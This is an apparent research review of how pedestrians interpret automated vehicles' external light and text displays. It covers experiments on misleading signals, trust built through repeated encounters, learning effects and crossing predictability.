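A display can give a pedestrian four kinds of information about the car. Each leaves her something to judge for herself:

| Message | What she still has to judge |
|---|---|
| The car is driving itself | Whether it has detected her and whether it will stop |
| The car has detected her | Whether it will yield |
| The car is yielding | Whether it is yielding to her, and for how long |
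| The car is about to move | Whether it would stop again if she were in its way |

Some designs use one light for two of these messages. *Toward a Holistic Communication Approach to an Automated Vehicle's Communication With Pedestrians* (2022) describes a band of light below the windscreen that glowed steadily while the car was driving itself and began to pulse 25 metres from the pedestrian to show that the car was yielding. Pedestrians new to driverless cars might not realise that only the pulsing was meant for them.

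A display can also instruct the pedestrian, for example with the word "Walk". In *Are eHMIs always helpful?*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) call instructions "egocentric" because they take the pedestrian's point of view. They use "allocentric" for messages that describe the vehicle, such as "Braking".

Telling a pedestrian to walk is riskier than telling her that the car is stopping, because the car can't guarantee that the instruction is right. It can make "I am stopping" true by stopping, but "Walk" is good advice only if the next lane is clear, no cyclist is overtaking the car, and the person reading the message is the one the car has stopped for. A pedestrian can also check a message about stopping by watching the car for the next second, but to check "Walk" she has to look over the whole road. The Swedish team that designed the light strip above the windscreen avoided instructions for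 this reason.

In a virtual-reality experiment by Ye and colleagues, the 45 participants rated instructions ("Walk" and "Stop") as more useful and satisfying than messages about the car ("Braking" and "Driving"). When only the cars in the near lane had displays, participants waited an average of 7.6 seconds before crossing with the instructions and 8.9 seconds with the messages about the car. They waited an average of 11.7 seconds when no car had a display.

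### Displays and standards in 2026

Waymo's cars have an LED display in a dome on the roof. Waymo (2023) described using it to show other road users that a passenger was getting out. Later that year the company added two messages, according to Maruccia's *Waymo driverless cars will introduce new visual cues to state their intentions*. Shifting grey and white rectangles mean that the car is yielding to pedestrians. A yellow pedestrian symbol, presumably meant for nearby drivers, means that someone is crossing. Waymo probably still used a yielding signal in August 2026, because the father in Noe Valley described one on the car that stopped near his daughter.

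These symbols are Waymo's own. Orlee Smith, a product manager at Waymo, said the company supported common signals for the whole industry, but Maruccia found other companies developing their own and warned that the roads could fill with incompatible signals. A pedestrian who has learned Waymo's rectangles in San Francisco may therefore not understand another company's signals.

The most detailed standard, SAE International's *Automated Driving System (ADS) Marker Lamp* (J3134, 2025), covers only a lamp that shows a car is driving itself. It gives guidelines for installing the lamp and for switching it on. SAE first issued J3134 in May 2019 and revised it in December 2025. It is a recommended practice, so following it is voluntary unless a law refers to it. According to Chen and colleagues, the 2019 version recommended turquoise and did not cover lamps that signal yielding, because SAE considered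 the research on them insufficient. They also list a 2018 technical report on external displays from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and two more that ISO was preparing when they wrote, one with design guidance and one on how to test people's responses. ISO technical reports set no requirements.

Turquoise lamps have reached the road mainly through Mercedes-Benz, whose Drive Pilot system drives the car at Level 3, with a person in the driver's seat who must be ready to take over. Mercedes-Benz has a permit to test the lamps on freeways in California and another to fit them to production cars in Nevada from model year 2026. The Californian permit initially ran for two years, according to Motor1's *Mercedes' New Automated Driving Indicator Lights Are Genius*. Pedestrians will see little of these lamps on freeways, but on an ordinary street the lamps would show that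 the person in the driver's seat may not be driving.

Turquoise is useful only if every carmaker reserves it for automated driving. According to the commentary published by Stanford CIS, nobody can rely on the colour if a car shows it while its automated system is switched off. The commentary adds that the public probably does not yet associate turquoise with automated driving, and that safety regulators in the major markets are generally sceptical of new external lamps. American lighting rules are strict, which helps explain why Mercedes-Benz needed special permits.

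### What a first-time viewer makes of a light

In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, 17 people looked at a car showing six light patterns, one at a time, and pressed "Stop" or "Go" on a phone app as quickly as they could. The car stood either at the crosswalk or 17 metres away, but the distance made no significant difference. Participants first guessed what the lights meant, then took the same test again after two minutes of training.

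| Pattern | What most people did before training | Average decision time before training | Average decision time after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady turquoise | Chose to cross | 2.9 s | 2.6 s |
| Steady amber | Were divided | 2.7 s | 2.3 s |
| Blinking twice a second | Chose to wait | 2.7 s | 3.1 s |
| Moving outwards four times a second | Chose to wait | 2.3 s | 2.8 s |
| Slowly expanding | Chose to cross | 3.2 s | 2.8 s |
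| Slowly shrinking | Chose to cross | 3.2 s | 3.0 s |

Once training had taught participants what amber meant, most of them waited when they saw it. Most also learned to wait when the light shrank. But even after training, they refused to cross when the light moved outward quickly, because they felt that this movement meant danger. Participants compared the fast patterns to a flashing pedestrian light and found the slow ones calming. Chen and colleagues advise designers to check each pattern against such intuitions and avoid patterns that conflict with them.

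The decision times are long for a pedestrian at the kerb. A car at 30 miles an hour covers between 31 and 43 metres in the 2.3 to 3.2 seconds that people needed. People spent some of that time finding and pressing a button, and the slow patterns took time to play out. Even so, someone who sees an unfamiliar light on a moving car may be working out what it means when she has to decide whether to cross.

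Untrained people mostly took a steady turquoise light to mean that they could cross. This is a problem because SAE recommends the same colour for marker lamps, which show only that the car is driving itself and stay lit even when it isn't going to stop. The risk may be small, because Chen and colleagues showed a much larger light than a marker lamp and offered people only two answers, so nobody could answer that the light gave no information about stopping. An assessor should allow that answer, and should count people who mistake a warning for a signal to cross separately from people who have no idea what a light means, because only the first group is likely to step out.

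Displays with familiar symbols do better. Lyu and colleagues tracked the eyes of 61 people as they watched videos of a car approaching at 50 kilometres an hour. The car had a driver, no driver, or no driver and an "automated" label on its bonnet. A fourth version added a roof sensor to the label, and a fifth also had a grille display that showed a moving pedestrian icon when the car was yielding. Participants pressed a key when they would have crossed. The researchers lost one person's data to a software fault.

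When the car yielded, it came to a complete stop eight seconds after it first appeared. People pressed the key after about 8.6 seconds with each of the first four versions, just after the car had stopped, but after 7.5 seconds with the pedestrian icon, before it stopped. They rated the icon's message 8.7 out of 9 for clarity, although the researchers had not explained it. The label got the lowest rating, 7.1. The label made people look at the bonnet more but did not change when they crossed, yet 68% said afterwards that such labels mattered to their decision.

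People may rate a message as clear but still misunderstand it. In one study, a display flashed an "AV" icon when the car was not going to yield. Participants rated this version clearer than the others, at 7.4 compared with about 5.8, but slightly more of them chose to cross in front of the car than with the other versions. Waymo's yellow pedestrian symbol could cause a similar mistake. A newcomer may take it for the figure on a green pedestrian light, but it only means that somebody else is crossing.

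A pedestrian also has to notice the display. Waymo puts its symbols on the roof, but the eye tracker recorded a look at the car's roof in only 8% of trials, compared with more than 80% for each of the other areas, including the grille and windscreen. The roof in the videos held only a sensor, though, so a lit display there might attract more attention.

A car's lights are harder to notice in daylight. Chen and colleagues had 28 people look straight ahead as a car approached at 5 kilometres an hour and say when they noticed either the car or its lights. They noticed the car first in sunshine and under cloud, but the lights first at night, so lights are most likely to help an inattentive pedestrian after dark. The same team also drove a car with lights through a campus and questioned eight people who had encountered it. Four remembered the lights, but none of those four knew how to respond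 to them.

### When the light comes on and the car keeps going

An experiment can show that people trust a display too much only if the display is sometimes wrong. Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2020) included such errors in *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, a study in the projection-room simulator at Leeds. Sixty people aged 18 to 35 each faced 50 approaches by a car that came round a bend at 30 miles an hour on a single-lane road. In three-quarters of the normal approaches in which the car yielded, a thick band of white light pulsed around its top edges and grille. The light came on one second before the car began to brake for half of the participants, and one second after for the rest. The researchers had told everybody that the light meant the car was yielding, and that a car without it might or might not yield.

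Before the 37th approach, each participant had seen the light come on 18 times in the main trials, and the car had stopped every time. On the 37th, the light came on when the car was 38 metres away, but the car kept its speed. When it passed, 19 of 53 people (36%) were in the road. The researchers had excluded seven other participants because they often walked in front of cars that weren't yielding, whatever the light showed.

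The light clearly caused this. Each of the 53 had already faced 12 approaches in which the car drove on with no light, and in only four of those 636 trials was someone in the road as the car passed. The car took 2.8 seconds to cover the 38 metres, but a person walking at 1.2 metres a second needs 3.5 seconds to cross a road of that width, so anyone who set off when the light came on could not get across in time at a normal pace. Some noticed that the car wasn't slowing and stepped back, but others were more than a metre into the road when it reached them.

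In normal trials, people entered the road sooner and understood the car better when the band lit up early, as intended. The first time the light was wrong, about the same share of each group was in the road, 10 of the 28 people used to the early light and 9 of the 25 used to the late one. When the light was wrong again on the 50th approach, five people used to the late light were in the road, but nobody used to the early light was. Kaleefathullah and colleagues had expected the opposite. They suggest that people with the early light learned from the first failure to wait and see whether the car braked, and that the late light left too little time for this. The difference comes from five people, and the researchers say the result needs to be replicated.

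The simulated car never reacted to pedestrians, whereas a working AV should brake when someone steps out, so the 36% does not mean that a real car would hit a third of such pedestrians. Even one second after the light came on, the car was about 25 metres away and could have stopped by braking at 3.6 metres per second squared. A collision would therefore need a second fault, such as a failure to detect the pedestrian. The participants also knew what the light meant and had repeatedly seen it signal correctly, unlike someone seeing it for the first time.

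### A car that slows for something else

A display can mislead pedestrians even when it works correctly. Kaleefathullah and colleagues point out that a car may signal that it is yielding to a different pedestrian further along the road. Lee, Sidorov and colleagues (2024) tested a similar case in *Hello, is it me you’re Stopping for?*. Thirty people wore headsets and stood beside a one-lane road, with a red traffic light and a queue of cars 34 metres beyond them. A car passed, and another followed three seconds behind it at 30 miles an hour. The second car began to slow 40 metres from the participant, either to stop for them or to join the queue. It stopped for the participant in 24 of every 30 trials.

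In one set of trials the car had no display. In another, a cyan band around the windscreen pulsed slowly whenever the car braked, and in a third the car flashed its headlights three times. Britain's Highway Code does not accept flashing headlights as a signal that a driver is giving way, but British drivers often use them for this. The researchers did not explain either signal.

Everybody crossed when the car was yielding to them. When it was slowing for the queue, people still crossed in more than half of the trials (57% with no display, 54% with the band and 57% with headlights). Most of these people set off as soon as the first car had passed. The signal affected those who hesitated, and who therefore decided when the car was between 39 and 6 metres away:

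| Share of trials in which people crossed at 6 to 39 metres | No display | Pulsing band | Flashing headlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car yielding to the participant | 21% | 21% | 34% |
| Car slowing for the queue | 11% | 7% | 17% |

People crossed about twice as often at these distances when the car was yielding, so they could tell the two kinds of braking apart to some extent. The headlights encouraged crossing whether or not the car was yielding. The unfamiliar band made no detectable difference.

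Hesitating was dangerous because a car slowing for the queue was still travelling at about 27 kilometres an hour when it reached the participant. At the published braking rate, the car took 3.8 seconds to arrive, which was just enough time for a participant who left at once to walk across the lane, as that takes about 3.5 seconds. Watching the headlights for the first 0.8 seconds left only 3.0 seconds to cross.

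The 29 participants in the analysis collided with the car 14 times, and 11 of the collisions followed flashing headlights. Collisions occurred in about 6% of the trials in which the car flashed its headlights while slowing for the queue, compared with less than 1% in the other two conditions. Five people accounted for all 14 collisions, so the evidence that headlights mislead some people is much stronger than the evidence about how many they mislead. Participants grew more cautious with practice, and 13 of the collisions happened in the first two of the three sets.

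The results of Lee and colleagues help explain those of Kaleefathullah and colleagues. People ignored a light they didn't understand, but relied on a signal whose meaning they knew, either from ordinary driving or because a researcher had just told them. A new light that a newcomer doesn't understand is unlikely to mislead her, but it doesn't help her either. Explaining the light makes it useful to her, but also makes it more likely to mislead her.

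Even children understand a green light without explanation. In a University of Iowa study, children aged 8 to 12 entered the road about 1.5 seconds sooner when a car's green light came on early. At 30 miles an hour a car covers 20 metres in that time, so the children lost much of their chance to see whether it was braking. Green is a poor choice for this light because children have learned to wait for green before crossing, while the light can signal only what that one car will do.

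### Displays on more than one lane

All of these experiments involved one approaching car with a display at a time. Ye and colleagues instead showed participants two streams of automated cars, moving at 14 kilometres an hour in neighbouring lanes. The cars in one lane yielded and those in the other did not. When there was a display, it showed words, either instructions or messages about the car.

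People waited less time before crossing when only one lane had displays than when neither did. When both lanes had displays, people had to read two sets of conflicting messages and waited longer, averaging 13.4 to 15.0 seconds compared with 11.7 seconds with no displays.

The researchers also estimated how often a yielding car's display led people to neglect the lane that wasn't yielding. They counted a participant as misled if she looked at that lane, and waited for it, for less time than was normal when the yielding cars had no display. By this measure, displays only in the near lane misled 42% of participants when they said "Walk" and 16% when they said "Braking". With displays only in the far lane, the figures were 53% and 11%. These estimates fit the argument against instructions, but they are inferred from short looks, and someone may look briefly because she has understood quickly.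 When both lanes had displays, the pattern reversed, with "Braking" in the near lane misleading about 30% and "Walk" about 4%.

The safety margin is firmer evidence because measuring it doesn't require guessing what people were thinking. Without displays, people left the near lane an average of 2.6 seconds before the next car arrived. With displays, the average was between 1.2 and 2.0 seconds, whatever the wording or lane. Serious conflicts in the near lane, defined as margins below 1.5 seconds, were more common among participants who trusted AVs or displays more, and less common among those who said they understood displays better. All 45 participants were aged 20 to 28 and nearly all were postgraduates. The paper's tables give conflicting figures, 35 and 10, for how many worked in transport.

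### Whether displays are needed

Researchers who favour displays argue that drivers' gestures were useful and must be replaced. Chen and colleagues cite research that eye contact makes drivers more likely to stop. They also cite a warning that pedestrians will lose confidence in cars that don't communicate their intentions. The experiments support part of this argument. With a correct display, people crossed sooner in Lyu's video experiment and in the Leeds simulator, and in Leeds they also felt less at risk.

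Others argue that the car's movement is enough to show what it will do. Research cited by Chen and colleagues found that drivers and pedestrians rarely use explicit signals, even in dense traffic. The lights that Chen and colleagues tested did not change when people would cross in front of an approaching car, and an earlier street trial in Arlington, Virginia, found that signals had little effect on behaviour. *Pedestrians’ Understanding of a Fully Autonomous Vehicle’s Intent to Stop* (2020) found that a quarter of people's decisions went against the display. Some refused to cross on green when the car was close, and some crossed on red when it was far away. In *A Study on the Effects of the Dynamic Features of Light-Based eHMI* (2026), the speed and pattern of a light's animation affected crossing, but the time gap affected it more. The review *eHMI* (2021) describes a street test without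 a display in which every pedestrian crossed without hesitating. However, the researchers judged hesitation from video and ran the test just after a roundabout, where cars are already slow.

Much of the disagreement about displays comes from differences in what the studies measure. The evidence for displays comes mostly from studies that use ones that are always right, and measure speed, comfort and clarity. The evidence against them comes from studies that make the display wrong, or put it on a car that is slowing for another reason, and count how many people step out. Both sets of results can be true of the same display. Settling the matter would require knowing how often a display on a real street lights up when the car is not yielding to the person looking at it, which none of these studies measured. If this happened once in 1,000 approaches, and 36% of people stepped out as they did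 in Leeds, about one approach in 2,800 would bring somebody into the road by mistake, and the car would usually have to brake for them. The benefit to the pedestrian is about a second saved on each crossing.

The benefit and danger of a display also depend on the encounter. A newcomer facing a single car that brakes early and stops well back can judge it by its movement without having learned anything, and a display would save her little time. If a carmaker adds one, it should light only when the car is already braking and is set to stop short of her path. Linking the display to the brakes would prevent the failure in the Leeds simulator, where the car never slowed. The planned stopping place matters too, because a display linked only to the brakes would also light when the car slowed for a queue.

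The case for a display is much stronger once the car has stopped, because a light can then warn pedestrians before the car restarts. This kind of warning worked on the Canadian test track. The pattern has to suit people who have never seen it, so fast blinking is a better choice than a slow or shrinking light. A display can also help after dark, when people may see it before they see the car.

On a road with several lanes, or where several people are waiting, a display should describe only its own car. Newcomers find "Walk" the easiest wording, but in these situations it is also the most likely to be false. Public education, which Chen and colleagues and Kaleefathullah and colleagues both recommend, should therefore teach people what each light means, that the signal may be for somebody else, and that they should see the car slowing before they step out.

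## How repeated encounters change trust and crossing

Most of the experiments described so far tested people within about an hour of their first encounter with a simulated driverless car. The same people might judge the car differently after ten encounters, or after living for a year in a city with robotaxis.

### What exposure can change

Repeated encounters with driverless cars can change what a pedestrian expects a car to do before it brakes, how well she understands its braking and lights, and how afraid she is. These can change separately, so someone who has walked past fifty robotaxis may no longer be afraid of them but still not know when they will give way.

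Researchers have to test the same people more than once to measure a change. Comparing people who often encounter driverless cars with people who don't is less reliable, because the two groups may differ in other ways, as the cyclists in Pittsburgh probably did.

Researchers also need a control for practice. Participants get better at using a button or headset and at judging one street, so they would probably decide faster in a third session even if every car had a driver. The simplest control is to repeat the same approaches with an ordinary car in every session. If judgements of the ordinary car improve as much as those of the driverless one, practice can explain both improvements.

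### Three sessions in Darmstadt

Joisten, Theobald and Abendroth (2022), in *Pedestrians’ Crossing Decisions While Interacting With Automated Vehicles*, used this control in a hidden-driver study in Darmstadt, Germany. They recruited 21 people aged 21 to 26 for three sessions within five days. A car drove straight towards each participant at 20 kilometres an hour, and the participant held down a button for as long as crossing in front of it felt safe. In half of the approaches the car began to slow 22 metres away and stopped about a metre short, and in the rest it kept going.

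In every session, the car first approached four times with its driver visible, then twenty times appearing driverless, with a band of lights on its roof. For one group, the lights showed only that the car was driving itself. For the other, the part of the band nearest the participant also lit up to show that the car had detected them, and pulsed when the car was yielding. The researchers explained the lights at the start of each session. They analysed data from 17 people, leaving out three who had learned about the hidden driver and one who dropped out.

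The table shows the share of the car's approach, from 40 metres away to 2 metres, during which people held the button:

| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Driverless" car that yielded | 80% | 83% | 86% |
| Ordinary car that yielded | 70% | 80% | 84% |
| "Driverless" car that drove on | 49% | 47% | 49% |
| Ordinary car that drove on | 46% | 47% | 48% |

When the car drove on, everyone felt safe at 40 metres and nobody did within 10. Assuming people let go of the button once and did not press it again, the scores for the "driverless" car imply that they let go when it was about 21, 22 and 21 metres away in the three sessions. At 20 kilometres an hour, those distances are 3.9, 4.0 and 3.9 seconds. After 60 approaches, the gap they accepted in front of a car that was not stopping was no shorter than on the first day.

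When the car yielded, people felt safe for longer in later sessions. The increase for the ordinary car was clearly not due to chance, but the increase for the "driverless" car was smaller and could have been. Participants had known ordinary cars all their lives, so the increase for the ordinary car probably came from getting used to the task. The ordinary car came first in each session, so on the first day people judged it just after learning to use the button. By the third session, people judged the two kinds of car almost identically, so the experiment gives little sign that they learned anything specific to driverless cars.

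The fuller display may have helped at close range. In the third session, everyone who had it felt safe in every trial once the yielding car was within 10 metres, while some people with the simpler lights let go of the button at around 5 metres. A benefit at this range is plausible, because pedestrians find it hard to tell what a slowly approaching car will do. But the groups had only ten and seven people, and their overall scores did not differ detectably.

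### A week of simulated crossings

Colley, Kornmüller and colleagues (2024) had 24 people in Germany cross a two-lane street in virtual reality on three days within a week (*Longitudinal Effects of External Communication of Automated Vehicles*). They crossed four times a day, with and without a light bar that pulsed when an automated car was yielding, and with or without human-driven cars in the traffic.

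| Average rating | Day 1 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the cars (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 4.11 |
| Perceived safety (−3 to +3) | 1.77 | 2.38 |
| Mental effort (1 to 20) | 6.17 | 4.54 |

Trust did not change detectably from day to day, contrary to the paper's summary. It was higher with the light bar, averaging 4.27 out of 5 compared with 3.98 without it. People finished crossing in 18.7 seconds on the third day, compared with 20.2 on the first.

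"Understanding" here means that participants agreed with statements such as "The system state was always clear to me." They may have agreed because the cars were easy to control. A car braked for anyone who stood right at the kerb, so participants could learn to stop the cars by standing there, without learning to interpret the light or the braking.

The researchers repeated the experiment online with 13 Germans and 15 Americans, who steered a figure across the street with a mouse and keyboard. Trust and understanding were again higher with the light bar, and neither changed detectably over the three days. The Americans found the task less demanding each day but collided with more cars. This looks like growing boldness, but it may also reflect a few people wandering in the road, since the researchers attribute the Americans' longer crossing times to three participants who took roundabout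 routes. The keyboard also made the task harder, and German participants reported nearly twice as much mental effort online as in the headset. The collisions are therefore weak evidence of how Americans cross real streets.

An earlier experiment, *A Longitudinal Video Study on Communicating Status and Intent* (Faas, Kao and Baumann, 2020), also used three sessions. According to Joisten and colleagues' summary, people decided faster, were more confident about crossing and felt safer as they gained experience. Other researchers report that trust also rose, which the headset experiment did not find. *Pedestrians' Understanding of a Fully Autonomous Vehicle's Intent to Stop* calls the Faas study's evidence of learning limited because it came from ratings.

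### Twenty minutes among real robotaxis

*The Formation of Trust in Autonomous Vehicles after Interacting with Robotaxis*, by Chang, Yi and colleagues, reports a study in which 33 people spent 20 minutes crossing a real road in China as many times as they safely could. The zebra crossing was about 15 metres long and had no traffic light. Commercial robotaxis operate in the area, and the robotaxi company Pony AI also sent a car back and forth across the crossing. The car's safety driver never intervened. Participants rated their trust in autonomous vehicles before and after the session.

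Trust rose, and it rose more among people who were receptive to driverless cars, such as those who felt safe crossing in front of one. Each extra point on the part of the receptivity questionnaire about feeling safe was associated with 0.69 points more trust before the crossings and 0.82 points more afterwards. But participants filled in the questionnaire only at the end, so a good experience during the 20 minutes could have raised both their receptivity and their later trust. The paper gives no average trust scores, so the size of the rise is hard to judge.

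The study can't show whether newcomers gained more trust than people used to the cars, because its analysis includes no measure of earlier encounters. Chang and colleagues describe the participants as not yet having experienced the car, but all of them lived near a robotaxi zone. The study also had no group that spent 20 minutes crossing in front of human-driven cars, so some of the new trust may have come from crossing a busy road many times unharmed.

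People who admitted to careless crossing, such as stepping out without checking the traffic, trusted AVs more both before and after the crossings, but their trust did not rise by detectably more than other people's. The data therefore don't show the learning that Chang and colleagues suggest, in which careless people came to trust the cars because the cars responded safely to their mistakes, whereas people who always let cars go first rarely saw one give way.

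Greater trust probably makes some people more willing to cross. Ye and colleagues summarise a Chinese survey of 589 people who watched virtual videos of a crossing. Those who trusted AVs more were more willing to cross. Chang and colleagues filmed their participants from a drone but have reported only the questionnaire results, so it is unknown whether participants accepted shorter gaps by the end.

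### Understanding or boldness

Someone who steps out sooner in front of a yielding car may have learned to recognise yielding, or may have become readier to step out in front of anything. Researchers can separate the two only by including cars that don't yield. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use for judgements of this kind, gives a number to each. Let H be the share of yielding cars in front of which she steps out, and F the share of cars that drive on in front of which she also steps out. The function z converts a share into its position on the normal curve (50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1). Then:

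- understanding: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- caution: c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

These invented figures show two people who start out the same:

| | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both, first session | 60% | 20% | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| Anna, fifth session | 80% | 10% | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| Beth, fifth session | 80% | 40% | 1.1 | −0.3 |

Suppose that after repeated encounters, Anna has learned to tell which cars will yield, while Beth is no better at this than before and has only become more willing to cross. An experiment in which every car yields could record both women crossing in 80% of trials, and the results would wrongly suggest that both had learned.

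The Darmstadt study meets this test, since people did not hold the button any longer for cars that drove on. *Effects of Pedestrian Behavior, Time Pressure, and Repeated Exposure on Crossing Decisions* (Colley, Bajrovic and Rukzio, 2022) reports a more alarming result from a headset experiment. Eighteen people had to cross a road where a continuous stream of automated cars signalled that they would not yield. The cars travelled at 50 kilometres an hour, at most 40 metres apart, which left gaps of under three seconds. If someone stepped out, the car braked hard and flashed red.

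All 18 participants stepped into the road. Each completed three runs, and every run included an emergency stop. There were four collisions. Between the first and third runs, the average wait on the pavement fell from 25 seconds to 18, trust rose from 3.28 to 3.67 out of 5, and mental effort fell. Self-rated understanding did not change detectably. One participant said they would cross on a real street too, "because the vehicle would stop anyway".

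The experiment's setup encouraged this. The researchers told participants to reach the other side and told them about the emergency brakes, and the stream of cars never ended. When asked about a real street, eleven said they would wait and five said they would cross. The participants had also learned that a car brakes for a person in the road, which is mostly true. But a pedestrian who acts on this is relying on the emergency brake, and the car won't stop in time if she steps out too close to it.

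Pedestrians may make fewer "errors" because they have become bolder rather than because they understand the car better. In *Pedestrians' Understanding of a Fully Autonomous Vehicle's Intent to Stop*, students judged 108 still pictures of a car with a display. Over half an hour they answered faster, looked at the display less often and made fewer errors. The researchers counted any decision that disagreed with the display as an error, including a refusal to cross on a green sign when the car was 9 metres away. The pictures did not show what the car did next, so the students may have learned to obey the sign.

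Experience can also make people more careful if it includes cars that slow for reasons other than letting them cross. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, cars sometimes slowed for a queue further on, and participants grew more cautious with practice. An assessor should therefore include such cars in every session, use approaches that participants have not seen before, and compare d′ at the start and end.

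### When the cars change

Pedestrians can correctly learn how driverless cars behave, only for that behavior to change. The Wall Street Journal reported that for years, a Waymo car that reached a stop sign at the same time as another car would let the other go first. By late 2025, one in San Francisco was pulling away alongside the car next to it to avoid waiting its turn, and residents described Waymo cars rolling through stop signs. Waymo says its cars are designed to stop fully. Chris Ludwick of Waymo said the cars had to drive more assertively for the company to expand in such a busy city.

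Human drivers vary, but driving habits across a city change slowly. A driverless car company can change how its entire fleet drives with a software update, and pedestrians get no sign of the change. People who know the cars well are most at risk from such a change, because they rely on what they have learned about how the cars behave.

Suppose a pedestrian has met 30 robotaxis and all of them yielded. After an update, one in 50 fails to yield in the same situation. She has about a 50% chance of meeting 34 more cars without seeing an exception (0.98^34), so she could go on believing for months that they always yield. When the exception comes, it is one car out of perhaps 65, and if she gives every encounter equal weight, it will barely change her expectation. This may be why the jogger whom Nordhoff and colleagues interviewed still felt confident after a turning car had failed to slow down.

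Regular users may also stop looking at the signals that could warn them. One participant in the week-long headset experiment said that the lights mattered at first but later "were no longer decisive". Riding in the cars can also mislead people. This seems to have happened on the Canadian test track, where passengers took an amber warning to mean that the car would stop.

Waymo has a reasonable argument, apart from traffic flow, for making its cars somewhat more assertive. If a car always gives way, pedestrians seem to risk nothing by stepping in front of it. Game theorists have predicted that people would then never wait for such cars, and the 54 emergency stops fit that prediction. More assertive cars could discourage people from stepping out, but the danger comes after the change, while people still cross as they did before.

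### Entering a new city

An operator could start with an introductory period in which cars brake early, stop well back and give way whenever in doubt, and then make them more assertive. The evidence suggests that the cautious period would raise trust quickly. In China, twenty minutes among cars that put safety first was enough to raise it, and people in Jayaraman and colleagues' simulator trusted cars more when they drove less aggressively. None of these studies followed people through a switch to more assertive driving. The plan could go wrong at that point, because pedestrians would have learned that the cars always give way, and this would no longer be true.

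A safer version would have the cars yield in the same situations from the first day, but at first brake earlier and wait longer before restarting. Pedestrians used to this would later find that the cars braked later and restarted sooner, which would surprise them less than a car that no longer stopped. A shorter wait could still leave a slow walker in the road when the car restarts, so the operator should shorten it last and in small steps.

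The evidence for public education is more direct. In *Directional Light-based External Human-Machine Interface with Onboarding* (2026), 30 people wearing headsets repeatedly met an automated car, with and without a strip of light on the windscreen. When the car yielded, the bright part of the strip moved towards the pedestrian's side. Half of the participants first watched a three-minute video explaining the light. The light led those who had watched the video to signal that it felt safe to cross 1.35 seconds sooner, compared with 0.48 seconds sooner for those who had not.

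The video also taught people what they would otherwise have learned over several encounters. In the study's statistical model, the light raised perceived safety by about 1.15 points on a seven-point scale for people who had seen the video, and this effect stayed the same throughout. For the others, the light made no difference at first, but its effect grew by 0.21 points with each encounter and reached the same size at about the seventh. More than half of that growth came from the car without a light, whose rating fell by 0.13 points per encounter, while the rating of the car with the light rose by 0.08.

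Participants who had seen the video also initially rated the car without the light 0.86 points lower than those who had not. If this holds outside the laboratory, one company's campaign about its own lights could make other companies' cars seem less safe. The difference is uncertain, though, because each group had only 15 participants.

The experiment included cars that didn't yield, but the published results cover only those that did, so they can't show whether the video made people better at telling cars that would yield from cars that wouldn't, or just quicker to press the button. *Learning a Simple Directional eHMI* (2026), a shorter account of the same experiment, cautions that crossing earlier is not necessarily safer. A campaign should include film of cars that drive on and of cars that slow for something other than the pedestrian. Explaining a light without this film could add to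 over-trust in displays. A researcher showed participants the video, whereas a company in a new city has to reach people who never use its app.

The operator could cheaply announce changes in driving style. For example, regular users could learn which habit to drop from a notice that cars will now set off sooner after a pedestrian has passed. The effect is uncertain, because many people would not see the notice, and those who did might not remember it at the kerb. The operator could test it by showing residents film of the new behaviour before the update and asking when they would step out.

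To find out whether any of these measures works, an operator or a city could test several hundred residents before the service opens and again after three months and a year, and run the same tests in a similar city without robotaxis. Results from the second city would show how much of the change came from practice with the test or from national news. Each round should include cars that yield and cars that don't, to show whether residents are becoming more like Anna or more like Beth.

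## What pedestrians do in the road

An AV's software has to predict where a pedestrian will be a few seconds from now. This is often difficult because pedestrians step off the kerb and stop, turn back halfway or break into a run. They do the same in front of ordinary cars, so seeing it in front of a driverless car doesn't show that the empty driver's seat caused it. Testing whether AVs make pedestrians less predictable requires a measure of predictability and a comparison, such as crossings in front of ordinary cars.

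### What counts as unpredictable

Five measures cover most of what people mean by the word:

| Behaviour | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Setting off at varying moments | The standard deviation of crossing initiation time, in seconds |
| Hesitating at the kerb | The share of people who stop or step back before they enter the road |
| Stopping or turning back midway | The share who stop in the road, or return to the kerb after entering it |
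| Changing speed suddenly | The share whose walking speed changes by more than a set amount, such as half a metre per second, within one second |
| Testing the car | The share who step out to see whether it will stop, which researchers can usually establish only by asking |

Wang, Ebel and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations*, also count a pause before stepping into the road as hesitation and a retreat after stepping into it as an aborted crossing. Only an aborted crossing puts the pedestrian in the car's path.

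A large spread in any of these measures can mean that people differ from each other or that each person behaves differently from one crossing to the next. Suppose three people each cross three times in front of a car that always approaches in the same way. In one group, the first person always sets off after 1 second, the second after 3 and the third after 5. In another group, everybody sets off once after 1 second, once after 3 and once after 5. The nine times have the same standard deviation in both groups, 1.6 seconds, but the first group is varied and the second is erratic. In general:

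total variance = variance between people's averages + average variance within each person

A car that meets each person once can't tell slow starters from erratic pedestrians, though the difference matters for finding a remedy. Software might learn to recognise a slow starter by age or gait, but it can't learn anything about an erratic person from how they crossed yesterday.

To show that the missing driver makes crossings less predictable, researchers would need a car to approach the same place in the same way, sometimes with a visible driver and sometimes without. Each person should meet both versions several times, so that researchers can separate the variation between people from the variation within one person's crossings. Most people on a street pass only once, so researchers there can measure only the total variation, and they need many people to do it. If 15% of pedestrians hesitate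 in front of an ordinary car and 25% in front of a driverless one, researchers would have to watch about 250 people with each car to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### A car with a driver disguised as a seat

The first field study of this kind took place at Stanford University in 2015. Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Ghost Driver*, hid a driver in a costume that looked like a car seat and added fake sensors and "Stanford Autonomous Car" stickers to the car. They filmed 49 people at the exit of a car park, where pedestrians have the right of way, and 18 at a roundabout popular with cyclists. Of the 30 people they interviewed, 24 had noticed that the car seemed to have no driver, and 26 thought it was driving itself.

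Most people crossed normally, judging by the paths they walked. Only two of the 67 went around the car to avoid walking in front of it. Both did so on the second day, when the driver approached faster, stopped later and briefly started again as someone was about to cross. One participant said, "while I was trying to cross it intended to start, so I stopped." Others slowed down or searched repeatedly for a driver.

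People therefore seem to have coped with the empty driver's seat until the car also moved oddly. The study can't establish this firmly, because the researchers tested the two driving styles on different days and did not report how many people hesitated on each day. They also did not test a car with a visible driver that lurched forward in the same way when it restarted, and such a car would probably have made people stop too.

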